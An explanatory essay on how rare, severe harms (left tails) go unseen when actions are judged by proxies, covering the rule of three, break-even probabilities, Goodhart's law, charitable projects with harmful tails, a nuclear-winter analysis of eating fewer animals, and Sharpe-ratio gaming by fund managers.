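# Left tails: how rare, severe harms go unseen when actions are judged by proxies

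## What a left tail is and how a good record can hide one

Most actions have a range of possible outcomes. On a graph that runs from the worst result to the best, the rare and very bad ones lie at the far left, in what statisticians call the left tail. A surgical technique may help almost every patient but tear a major artery in one operation out of several thousand. A loan portfolio may pay steady interest for fifteen years and lose everything in the sixteenth. The surgeon and the lender take on these risks when they act, even if the harm never occurs.

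Nobody can observe all the consequences of an action, so people usually judge it by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the full value of those consequences, such as a complication rate, a yearly return or user ratings. A proxy can track common outcomes closely but carry almost no information about rare ones, because there are few or no observations of them. An action can therefore look good on every measure in use and still do more harm than good.

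The usual measure of whether an action does more harm than good is its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by probability. An action's sign is positive if its expected value is higher than the alternative's and negative if it is lower. The sign therefore depends on the alternative, so a project can be positive compared with doing nothing but negative compared with the next best use of the same money.

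Some tails are also heavy, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough for a few of them to dominate the total or the average. Formally, the probability of a result more extreme than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) describe a heavy tail more concretely as one where the largest observation stays of the same order as the sum of all observations, however many there are. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that charitable projects may have a heavy tail on the harmful side as well as the beneficial one.

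### Actions A and B

Suppose somebody must choose between two actions. Action A always yields +1. Action B yields +1.2 on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and −2,000 on the other one. The units could be dollars, years of healthy life or anything else that adds up. B's expected value is

0.999 × 1.2 − 0.001 × 2,000 ≈ −0.8,

so its sign is negative against A and also against doing nothing.

A proxy that records ordinary results gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 1, so anyone who ranks by it picks B. Testing does not easily correct this choice. The chance that B shows no harm in 300 independent trials is 0.999^300, or about 74%. In the other 26%, B looks worse than it is, because a single −2,000 lowers the average of 300 trials to about −5.5. No record of that length has an average near B's true average of −0.8.

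Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats this as a general property of very skewed quantities. Rare events determine the average, and a sample must be large to represent them properly. Under some power laws of the "80/20" type, 92 percent of observations fall below the true mean. If the long tail consists of losses instead, 92 percent of observations are better than the true mean. For B the figure is 99.9 percent, but its losses are limited, and a few hundred thousand trials would bring the average close to −0.8. With a heavy tail, the next loss may exceed all the earlier ones combined, and the average may not settle within any period that matters to the person deciding.

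### One decision and many cases

The word "tail" is used for two different spreads, and arguments about risk often mix them up. One is the spread of possible outcomes of a single decision, only one of which will happen. The other is the spread of actual results across people, uses or projects when many people take up a practice.

Suppose B is a single decision, such as building a particular dam. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nothing goes wrong and the dam is remembered as a success. With only one dam, there is no sample from which to estimate the risk, so the evidence has to come from engineering or from what happened to similar dams.

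Now let a million people each use B independently. About 1,000 of them will almost certainly suffer the harm. The total is roughly −800,000, although the typical user is at +1.2 and would recommend B to a friend. The tail now consists of actual people, and an investigator who looks for the worst results will find them. "Only one in a thousand" sounds like a remote chance when it describes the dam, but here it is the share of users who are harmed.

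The expected value per use is the same in both versions, but the evidence differs, especially when the cases share a cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a product has a design flaw that will hurt all of its million users, and that without the flaw nobody will be hurt. A survey of all million users will then most likely find nobody hurt. Because those million good results are not independent, any calculation based on the number of trials has to count them as one.

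### The rule of three

What does a clean record establish, then? Let p be the unknown probability of the harm in one trial. The chance of getting through n independent trials without it is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The rule of three states this result: after n trials with no events, the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability is about 3/n. The approximation is good for n above 30 and acceptable for smaller n. At n = 20, it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

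Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for the new keyhole operations. They took well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, and calculated the bound for each. The bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 procedures to 12 in 100, the latter for a series of about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues therefore thought it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole appendectomy the method of choice based on a single study. They also cautioned that a small series has a high bound because it contains little information, and that a high bound does not necessarily mean the operation is more dangerous.

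For B, 300 clean trials give a bound of 1 in 100, ten times the true probability. If p were 1 in 100, B's expected value would be about −18.8 per use. A clean record of 300 trials is therefore compatible with any expected value from +1.2 down to −18.8 per use.

### Break-even probabilities

A more useful question is how small p would have to be for B to be worth choosing. The break-even probability is the probability of the severe harm at which an action's benefits and harms exactly cancel. Against doing nothing, B breaks even when

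1.2 × (1 − p) − 2,000 × p = 0,

which gives p = 1.2/2,001.2, or about 1 in 1,670. Against A, the left side must equal 1 instead of 0, and then p = 0.2/2,001.2, or about 1 in 10,000. The second threshold is six times stricter because B's advantage over A is only 0.2, and that small advantage has to pay for the whole of the tail.

The rule of three turns each threshold into a number of trials, since 3/n has to come down to p.

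| True probability of harm | Expected value of B | Chance that 300 trials show no harm | Harmless trials needed to push the 95% bound this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −18.8 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.8 | 74% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,670 (equal to doing nothing) | 0 | 84% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (equal to A) | +1 | 97% | 30,000 |

The third column shows why the record is weak evidence. A clean run of 300 is likely even if B is harmful, and only somewhat more likely if B is fine. The last column shows what stronger evidence would require, but collecting it means risking the harm. If p is 1 in 1,000, then 5,000 trials of B will bring five disasters on average, with losses of 10,000 against gains of about 6,000. Nobody can run such repeated trials for a harm that can happen only once.

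The break-even probability is still useful, because choosing between A and B requires knowing only whether p is above or below 1 in 10,000. Evaluators may be able to judge that from the mechanism or from comparable actions, even when trials cannot settle it. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that would reverse the verdict on an action if the evaluator took it into account. The possible −2,000 outcome is a crucial consideration for B whenever its probability is above the threshold. An action is robust if it stays good under every reasonable change in the assumptions behind the judgment. B would be robustly better than A only if every reasonable estimate of p were below 1 in 10,000. A is robust only because the example gives it no tail, and real alternatives usually have one.

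*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains why it is a mistake to use the bound of 3/n as p in the expected-value sum. Its example is a new contrast agent for radiology. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives the new agent a ceiling of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, while the raw frequency is zero. Neither figure is a sensible estimate. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one believes about p before the trials. Their prior has the old agent's risk as its mean and puts a 95% chance on p being below 0.75%, which is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the chance that the next patient reacts is 0.022%.

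The same calculation for B depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a 1 in 302 chance of harm on the next trial after 300 clean ones, and an expected value of −5.4 for B. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing in advance, gives 1 in 602 and −2.1. The contrast-agent prior gives about 1 in 7,800 and +0.94, which makes B better than nothing and slightly worse than A. All three results use the same 300 trials, so disputes about rare harms tend to become disputes about the prior and the grounds for it.

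Using the ceiling is not reliably cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was taken to be 3/13,000, but 5.3% under the paper's own estimate of 1 in 14,000. The more pessimistic view of the test made the disorder look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that when people compare interventions by the rule of three, the pessimism compounds as probabilities combine, and the resulting assessments may be incoherent.

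### Goodhart's law

An incomplete proxy can become less reliable when people use it to choose actions. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people select actions by it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, using G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it.

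*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise. If M = G + noise, selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and positive noise, so G will predictably fall short of M. This happens with every imperfect metric. The effect is usually mild, because a higher M still goes with a higher G on average, but it can be much worse if the noise has a heavy enough tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* examines that case.

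*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. The evaluator may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the range of the data, or the process itself may change past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the relationship between measured speed and damage changes in the storms that do the most damage.

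*Causal* Goodhart comes from the intervention itself. Someone who relies on a wind-speed model to build many windmills slows the wind that the model described. A teacher who changes the grades raises M without improving learning.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. One example is Campbell's law, under which the pressure on others to corrupt a social indicator grows as officials rely on it more heavily. Another is the possibly legendary story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

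*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the original law does not seem to have been about ordinary regression toward the mean. Both objections have some merit. For left tails, though, the labels matter less than the question they help us ask, which is whether the tail was there all along or whether choosing by the proxy introduced it.

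### Neglect and selection

That question separates two errors. One is neglect, which means leaving a harm out of the sum. It can happen even when the evaluator is judging a single action, as when somebody values B at +1.2 because the −2,000 never came up. The evaluator can correct it by adding the missing term, even with a rough probability.

To see the effect of selection, suppose an agency must choose among 100 candidate projects, 90 like A and 10 like B. A project picked at random has an expected value of about +0.82. But the agency runs 300 trials of each project and funds the one with the best average. Any B that shows no harm in its trials beats every A, and the chance that all ten Bs show a harm is less than one in 700,000. The agency is therefore practically certain to fund a B, with an expected value of −0.8, even though only a tenth of the candidates are Bs.

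Selection does this only if the harm tends to accompany a high score. If one project in ten carried a hidden risk regardless of its results, the top scorer would also have a one in ten chance of carrying it, and the only error would be ignoring that risk. But hidden risks and high scores often go together, because taking a risk can improve ordinary results. Taleb and Sandis give the example of a builder who raises his profit by cutting corners in the foundations, where an inspector is least likely to look.

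They argue formally that pushing risk into the left tail is the best strategy for anyone who gets a share of the gains, pays back none of the losses, and keeps the position as long as past results look good. A and B show the same effect if an operator earns a tenth of every gain, for up to 300 rounds, and loses the job at the first disaster. The operator earns 30 with A and can expect about 31 with B, while the owner's expected result (before paying the operator) drops from +300 to about −208. This can happen even if the operator is honest and unaware of the tail, because it is enough for owners to keep whoever has the best record.

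Choosing people by results raises a similar difficulty, which Denrell and Liu (2012) describe in their title, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Selecting over a longer period does not always solve this. It helps in the A and B example, where only about 5% of Bs would still have a clean record after 3,000 trials. But in a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of those who survive selection may first rise and later fall, even though skill in the model is unrelated to risk-taking.

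### Why a tail stays out of sight

Evaluators miss left tails for several reasons, and a longer record cures only one of them.

Sometimes nobody measures the harm. It may fall on people outside the trial, appear after the study has closed, or be of a type the study doesn't record. A million trials can then show no harm, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, but that bound applies only to the harms that were measured. More trials of the same sort would lower the bound but still wouldn't cover the unmeasured harms.

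Where the evaluator does count the harm, there may be too few observations, as with 300 trials of B. This is the case that more data can fix, provided the trials are independent and people can tolerate the failures. Pooling results from similar actions adds observations but requires an assumption about how similar the actions are.

An action may change the risks, so that even a long and accurate record describes conditions that no longer exist. A full program may change its surroundings far more than the pilot project did. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* cites the Chinese campaign that killed birds as pests and connects it with mass starvation, though that famine had other causes too. The essay observes more generally that perverse effects may become obvious only after long delays, by which time the early results have already persuaded everybody.

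Finally, the model may be wrong. The probability of an event that has never happened has to be calculated, and the calculation depends on assumptions about the far end of the range, where there is the least evidence to check them against. Taleb and Sandis assert that small calibration errors can turn a probability of 1 in a million into 1 in 50, and they name the Fukushima nuclear plant as a case of that type. A far smaller shift would change the verdict on B. Someone who calculates p as 1 in 20,000 should choose B, but that choice is wrong if the calculation is off by a factor of three.

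## Charitable projects that can do great harm as well as great good

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to improve the world. Much of the movement's advice rests on the empirical claim that the best causes, interventions and charities do orders of magnitude more good than the average ones and account for a substantial part of all the good that altruists do. Kokotajlo and Oprea call this claim the Heavy Tail Hypothesis. If it is true, donors should put a lot of effort into comparing charities before they give. They should also be willing to back long shots, because one great success can make up for many failures. And they should distrust historical averages, because a record without a great success understates what similar projects might achieve.

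Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that the usual reasons to expect a heavy tail of good projects are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harmful ones. A donor who backs long shots tends to assume that a failed project is worth about zero. If some failures are hugely harmful, the case for long shots depends on how often they backfire and how badly.

### Do the same arguments support a harmful tail?

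Effective altruists often start from examples of enormous success, such as the eradication of smallpox. There are also examples of enormous harm, possibly including the Chinese campaign against birds, although a government ran it, not a charity. Critics of aid often point to much smaller harms. *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* (John Q, 2024) discusses the philosopher Leif Wenar's example of people using antimalarial bed nets for fishing, which may deplete the fish. That could be serious for a village, but the harm would be far smaller than the benefit of eradicating smallpox. A few cases of great good or great harm show that extreme outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

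*Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* points out that people look for effective projects and slowly abandon those that fail, so the observed distribution can have a fat tail even if the underlying one does not. This selection should also thin the harmful tail, but only by removing projects whose harm somebody notices.

80,000 Hours (2023), a careers organization, summarizes figures on health interventions published by the philosopher Toby Ord. The best interventions were about 50 times as cost-effective as the median and about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Carrying out only the top fifth would do about 80% as much good as carrying out all of them. The spread was roughly lognormal (the logarithms of the values followed a bell curve). These figures are evidence of a tail of very beneficial interventions in global health, but they cannot show whether there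 is also a tail of very harmful ones. A lognormal quantity is never negative, and "10,000 times the worst" makes sense only if the worst intervention did some good.

Even the beneficial tail is in dispute. *Effectiveness* (2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who objected that data presented by Eva Vivalt showed estimated effects close to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. This may be compatible with the finding that projects differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, because projects with similar effects can have very different costs.

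Evaluations can also leave out the people a project makes worse off. Koch and Klop, in *Effective altruism’s blind spot* (2026), describe a cash transfer program in the Philippines. World Bank evaluators found 40% less stunting (low height for age) among participants' children but did not look at other families. Other researchers at the Bank later found 34% more stunting among children whose families had received no cash. Food prices had risen, including a 25% rise for eggs, and stunting increased most in remote villages where many residents were receiving money. If the two groups were equal in size and started from the same rate, the harm would cancel most of the benefit. Koch and Klop also cite an analysis from Nigeria in which an extra dollar of HIV aid per person was associated with an 8% to 31% lower probability of routine vaccination.

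One proposal is that evaluators routinely measure effects on non-recipients and lower their estimates of a project's benefit to account for plausible harms that are hard to quantify. The Philippine case is a good reason to do this. But the harm in that case shrinks a large benefit toward zero, which is much less severe than a disaster that outweighs hundreds of successes. The existing studies therefore do not establish that the harmful tail is as heavy as the beneficial one, and few of them could have detected it if it were.

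Another argument is based on how charity differs from markets. In a competitive market, investors fund the best opportunities until the returns fall, and firms that lose money eventually close. Donors face much less of this pressure because somebody else receives what they pay for, so an exceptionally good charity can go short of money for years. An exceptionally harmful one can also keep its funding for years, since the people it harms are not its customers. This argument explains why extreme projects survive, but not how many begin, and courts, regulators and host governments do stop some harmful ones.

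Kokotajlo and Oprea add an argument from crowding out. Somebody who takes up an important goal may discourage a more competent person from pursuing it. If the goal then goes unmet, the loss is as large as the success would have been. Suppose a project adds V with probability a and prevents somebody else's V with probability b. Its expected value is

(a − b) × V,

which is negative if b is greater than a. A newcomer who draws money away from a team close to success could easily be in that position. If the ratio of b to a is the same for large and small goals, the harmful tail is a mirror image of the beneficial one, scaled by b/a. Of all the arguments, this one gives the best reason to expect harms as large as the benefits. It cannot produce a harm larger than the value of the goal, though, and it applies only where somebody else would have done the work.

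A more mathematical argument is that a project's impact is the product of many factors. The good done by a bed net program, for example, is roughly the number of nets, times the share that people use, times the infections each net prevents, times the deaths per infection. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms tends toward a bell curve, so the product tends toward a lognormal distribution. If each of ten factors can be three times or one third of its typical value, the product can range from about 1/59,000 of its typical value to about 59,000 times that value. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that the distribution of charitable projects should have tails at least as heavy as a lognormal distribution's. Lognormal tails are heavy, though less extreme than the ones Taleb and Sandis describe.

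Those factors are all positive, so their product is too, and the argument explains why effects vary widely in size but not whether they are good or bad. Harm can be added simply by multiplying by another factor that is +1 for 99% of projects and −1 for the rest, independently of size. The harmful tail then has exactly the same shape as the beneficial one, but the average project is still worth 98% of what it would be without harm. For the average to become negative, the mean harmful project would have to be more than 99 times as large as the mean good one. The average therefore depends heavily on whether the projects that go wrong are also the biggest. Some projects also do good and harm at once, as when food aid feeds people but lowers the prices that local farmers receive. If the benefit and the harm are separate products of factors, the difference between them can have two heavy tails,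 but the tails need not be equally heavy.

Finally, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the tails are thin, because an evaluator's uncertainty about a project's effectiveness spans many orders of magnitude before any research is done. This is reasonable as advice to an evaluator who knows nothing. But uncertainty about one project is different from variation among actual projects, and a thousand projects can each look very uncertain in advance and still turn out much alike. The argument also leaves open how to divide the uncertainty between good and harm. If the split is even, the expected value is zero, and modest evidence in either direction is enough to make it positive or negative.

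### When most projects are good and the average is bad

Kokotajlo and Oprea are on firmer ground with a conclusion that needs only the possibility of a harmful tail. Consider a class of 1,000 projects. Of these, 990 are worth +1 each, nine are worth +100, and one is worth −5,000. The average is

(990 × 1 + 9 × 100 − 5,000) / 1,000 ≈ −3.1.

So the class as a whole is harmful even though 99.9% of its projects are good. An evaluator who studies 100 randomly chosen projects has a 90% chance of missing the disaster. The 999 good projects average about +1.9, so the sample will probably look fine.

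Kokotajlo and Oprea contrast this with a view they attribute to the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, that a class of projects is worth about as much as its best member. By that rule, the class is worth about +100. The rule makes sense for a donor who can pick out the +100 projects and fund only those. It fails for a government deciding whether to expand the whole class, for a donor who cannot tell the projects apart in advance, or when the project that looks best on paper turns out to be worth −5,000.

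The example also shows the value of prevention, since stopping the one disaster is worth 5,000, while all the other projects together are worth 1,890. A screening process that stops no good projects makes the class positive on average if it has more than a 62% chance of catching the harmful one. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore count preventing very harmful projects as a beneficial intervention in its own right, which strengthens the case for research into what could go wrong. They add that whole classes of projects, such as foreign aid, food aid or billionaire philanthropy, could do more harm than good, though their argument does not show that any of these three does.

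### Crucial considerations and left tails

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general account of how a verdict can reverse. He suggests that, for a utilitarian, a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some intermediate goal. He illustrates this with a hiker who is adjusting his course and working out how much water he can pour away to lighten his load when he notices that the magnet in his compass has come loose. All his adjustments are worthless, because the needle may be pointing anywhere.

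Bostrom calls a series of such considerations that point in opposite directions a deliberation ladder. Someone may decide to vote because one candidate is better, then decide not to because a single vote almost never changes the result. But an election affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may justify voting. Yet if the election is close enough for one vote to matter, about half of the voters prefer the other candidate, which casts doubt on the voter's own judgment. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the considerations run out where a person happens to stop thinking.

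Bostrom suspects that this happens more often to people with very broad moral aims than to people pursuing a good life for themselves. Billions of people have tried to stay healthy and raise families, and they have learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of improving the world over millions of years. People use shortcuts instead, which Bostrom compares to those of a chess program. The program cannot calculate to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by the pieces left, their mobility and the safety of the king. Economists use output, unemployment and inequality in a similar way. These measures are proxies, and they often omit the things that turn out to be crucial considerations.

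In a commentary on Kokotajlo and Oprea's paper, Vasco Grilo connected this idea with theirs. He wrote that an action may look robustly good only because evaluators have ignored its left tail, so left tails may conceal crucial considerations. This is true of only some actions, and identifying them requires a break-even calculation.

### Eating fewer animals before a nuclear winter

One of Grilo's examples is eating fewer farmed animals. The usual argument for this is that many of these animals, especially chickens, live in severe pain. Grilo stopped eating animals for that reason but came to doubt whether the overall effect was good (*Do you think decreasing the consumption of animals is good/bad?*, 2023). Farmers need much more cropland to produce calories from animals than from plants, so if people ate fewer animals, farmers would grow less feed and use less land. This seems efficient in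 normal years, but after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, soot or dust could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. People could then slaughter the animals and eat the crops meant for them, and a smaller livestock industry would leave less of both.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, estimated how bad such a famine might be. They modeled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, and calculated the effects on crops and fish. More than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures are total deaths, but the calculation should include only the additional deaths that would occur because there was less feed to redirect.

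Let r be the fraction by which animal farming shrinks, S the suffering that the end of all animal farming would prevent each year, and p the annual probability of a nuclear winter. Let N be the number of additional people who would starve in that winter if there were no animal feed to redirect, and L the years of healthy life lost per death. If benefits and harms both grow in proportion to r, which is itself a guess, then

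net benefit per year = r × (S − p × N × L).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

p* = S / (N × L).

The fraction r drops out, so the sign is the same for a small reduction as for a large one. The unit below is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost.

| Input | Starting value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S, suffering prevented | 38 billion DALYs a year | Grilo's estimate that the lives of all farmed animals are 4.64 times as bad as all human lives are good, multiplied by 8.2 billion people. Treating a year of human life as one DALY is a guess. |
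| N, additional deaths | 500 million | A guess: one tenth of the 5 billion deaths estimated by Xia and colleagues |
| L, loss per death | 29.2 DALYs | Grilo's figure, from worldwide deaths in 2021. Applying it to famine is a guess. |

These values give p* = 38 billion / 14.6 billion, or 2.6. No probability can exceed 1, so eating fewer animals would do more good than harm even if a nuclear winter were certain to begin every year.

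Grilo reached a similar view in 2024. He estimated that sunlight-blocking disasters cause 161,000 deaths a year on average, or 4.7 million DALYs, compared with a burden of 180 billion DALYs for farmed animals. The farmed-animal figure measures how far the animals fall short of fully healthy lives, so it suits policies that improve their lives. Eating fewer animals reduces the number that live instead, so the table uses his earlier, lower estimate.

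*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on leaves as emergency food, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. When Grilo wrote in 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 13% chance of a global thermonuclear war by 2070, or about 0.3% a year. The chance of a nuclear winter may be lower than either figure, since a war might produce too little soot to cause one. If every nuclear winter killed 5 billion people, Grilo's average of 161,000 deaths a year would correspond to a probability of about 1 in 31,000 a year, some 300 times lower than 1%.

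The verdict survives that disagreement, at least with the starting values, but it is more sensitive to other inputs:

| Change from the starting values | Break-even probability per year | Verdict at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller war: 200 million additional deaths (a guess, one tenth of 2 billion) | None | Good |
| Everyone who would have survived the larger war starves: 3.2 billion additional deaths | 41% | Good |
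| Animal suffering counts for 1/100 as much (a guess) | 2.6% | Good |
| Animal suffering counts for 1/1,000 as much (a guess) | 0.26% | Harmful |
| Chickens' lives are slightly good on balance | Not needed | Harmful for chickens, even without a war |

At 1% a year, the sign changes once animal suffering counts for less than about 1/260 of Grilo's estimate. Someone who thinks chickens feel very little could hold that view, and for them the nuclear winter is a crucial consideration. The last row involves no rare event. Grilo's estimate assumes that disabling pain, which prevents an animal from enjoying anything, is 100 times as bad as what he calls hurtful pain. If it were only ten times as bad, the lives of conventionally raised chickens would come out about 3% as good as human lives, and preventing them would be a loss. Grilo finds that ratio quite implausible, but it shows that the everyday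 part of the calculation can be as sensitive to its assumptions as the part about rare events.

The formula also leaves out everyone born after the famine begins. A worse famine might make the permanent collapse of civilization more likely. Suppose the lost future were worth a million years of 8.2 billion healthy lives, a guess with very little evidence behind it. At a 1% annual risk of nuclear winter, the missing feed would cancel out the benefit to animals if it raised the chance of permanent collapse in each winter by about 1 in 2,200. A left tail could then reverse the verdict. But the same future might contain farmed animals, and by Grilo's own 2023 figures a world that kept farming them on today's scale would be worse than nothing. The term for collapse may therefore be huge, but it could be positive or negative. Grilo also lists effects on wild animals, climate and pandemics. In 2023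 he reached what philosophers call cluelessness, concluding that he did not know whether reducing consumption at scale was good or bad.

### Other ways to keep food in reserve

Even if the world needs a food reserve, it could store grain instead of keeping livestock, which by the estimate above causes 38 billion DALYs of suffering a year. Somebody would have to pay for the grain, because existing stocks would not be enough. *What to eat during impact winter* suggests that retailers' inventories would last only a few weeks. Grilo agreed in a reply to a commenter that planning for disasters and researching resilient foods, which people can produce with little sunlight, would be more cost-effective than eating more animals. The options include seaweed, simple greenhouses and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. He still considers redirecting animal feed to people one of the best ways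 to increase the food supply once a disaster has begun.

In EastMojo's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people* (2022), members of Xia's team report that redirecting feed and cutting household waste would soften the effects of a regional war, but only in major food exporters such as Russia, the United States and Australia. The feed surplus is also a share of the harvest, so it shrinks when the harvest fails. These points suggest that the guess of 500 million additional deaths may be too high, although the team's results depend on what happens to trade. The team assumed that countries would stop exporting food, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, including Grilo, are more hopeful about adaptation and continued trade in their manuscript *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global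 Famine*.

The surplus might also outlast a fall in meat consumption. One commenter on Grilo's essay argued that American farmers would keep growing many of the same crops and sell them for biofuel, with help from a powerful corn lobby. People could eat those crops in an emergency, and Xia's team assumed they would eat some. If the commenter is right, a modest reduction in animal farming would spare animals without removing much of the reserve.

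Other evidence makes the harm more uncertain in both directions. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome than Xia and colleagues do. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* notes that researchers have not calibrated crop models to the light levels of a nuclear winter, so harvests could be better or worse than estimated. Cattle, though not chickens, might also be worth keeping for their labor as well as their feed. *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge et al., 2025) estimates that farmers using draught animals could feed over half of the world's population by the fourth year of a severe nuclear winter, even without machines or fertilizer.

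Grilo prefers campaigns for better living conditions to campaigns against eating animals. Better conditions greatly reduce the animals' suffering but, at least in the near term, leave most of the livestock and feed in place. A donor worried about famine can therefore help farmed animals without reducing the food reserve much, whatever the probability of a nuclear winter.

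## Investment funds judged by their Sharpe ratio

Judging funds by their Sharpe ratio can itself create a left tail, because managers know how investors will rank them and can choose risks that improve their ranking. By contrast, a donor's choice of measure for judging animal farming doesn't affect the probability of a nuclear winter.

One of the most common measures is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed in 1966. It takes a fund's excess return, meaning its return above that of a safe asset such as short-term government debt, and compares the average with the spread:

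Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess return.

For scale, the S&P 500 index of large American companies had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.45 from 1926 to 2000, according to *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002).

Suppose a fund gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses everything in the other one, while the safe asset pays nothing. Its average monthly return is

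0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01%,

so its true Sharpe ratio is slightly below zero. But the chance of 60 months without a loss is 0.99^60, or about 55%. An investor who looks at the fund after such a run sees a total gain of 82% and a standard deviation of zero, which makes the measured Sharpe ratio infinite. By the rule of three, 60 clean months are compatible with a monthly risk of ruin as high as 5%, and the fund breaks even at just under 1%. Bringing the bound down that far would take 25 clean years.

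Such a record outranks that of any sound fund with ordinary ups and downs. Choosing the fund with the highest Sharpe ratio can mislead investors even when no fund has a hidden tail. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that the best of 30 funds would show a ratio of 2.04 on average even if all 30 had a true ratio of zero.

### How to raise the ratio without skill

A real fund can come close to this pattern by selling put options, in effect selling insurance against a crash. A put gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, by a certain date. The fund receives a premium and must buy the asset at the strike if the holder chooses to sell, however little it is then worth. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a fund sells a put with a strike of 93 for a premium of 0.50. If the index ends at 93 or above, the fund keeps the 0.50. If it ends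 at 70, the fund pays 93 for something worth 70 and loses 22.50 after the premium, which is 45 times the premium.

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a set price, called the strike. A fund that owns the index and sells a call on it receives a premium and gives up any gain above the strike.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch asked which combination of such bets gives the highest Sharpe ratio to a manager who cannot predict anything. They began with analysts who always know which companies in an industry will beat the others. In American share data for 1981 to 1999, money spread equally across these analysts' picks would have gained 64% a year on average and never had a losing year. Its Sharpe ratio would still have been only 4.26, because the ratio counts the difference between a good year and a very good one as risk. Discarding all gains above the worst year's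 would have made the return constant and the ratio infinite. A manager can therefore raise the ratio by selling the chance of large gains.

The next step is to decide what to buy with the proceeds. Let p be the true probability of some state of the market, and q the price today of a claim that pays $1 in that state (leaving interest aside). For a portfolio with an average excess return of m, Goetzmann and colleagues show that the standard deviation is smallest when

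return in a state = m + (m / S²) × (1 − q/p),

where S is the highest possible Sharpe ratio, and S² is the sum of q²/p over all states, minus 1. Only q/p differs between states. It is high in a crash, because investors will pay more than the odds justify for money that arrives when they are poor. The formula therefore puts the worst returns where insurance is most expensive, which means that the manager sells that insurance.

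An invented market with three possible states shows the result:

| | Crash | Ordinary year | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability, p | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Price of a $1 claim, q | $0.10 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Excess return of the index | −30% | 0% | +20% |
| Excess return of the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio | −37.5% | +2.5% | +12.5% |

Both rows of returns average 2.5%. Compared with the index, the manager's portfolio earns more in an ordinary year, but it earns less in a boom and loses more in a crash. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.25, only 9% higher than the index's 0.23. But there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a crash, and without the crash years the ratios are 0.52 for the index and 1.13 for the portfolio, so the record would greatly overstate the manager's advantage.

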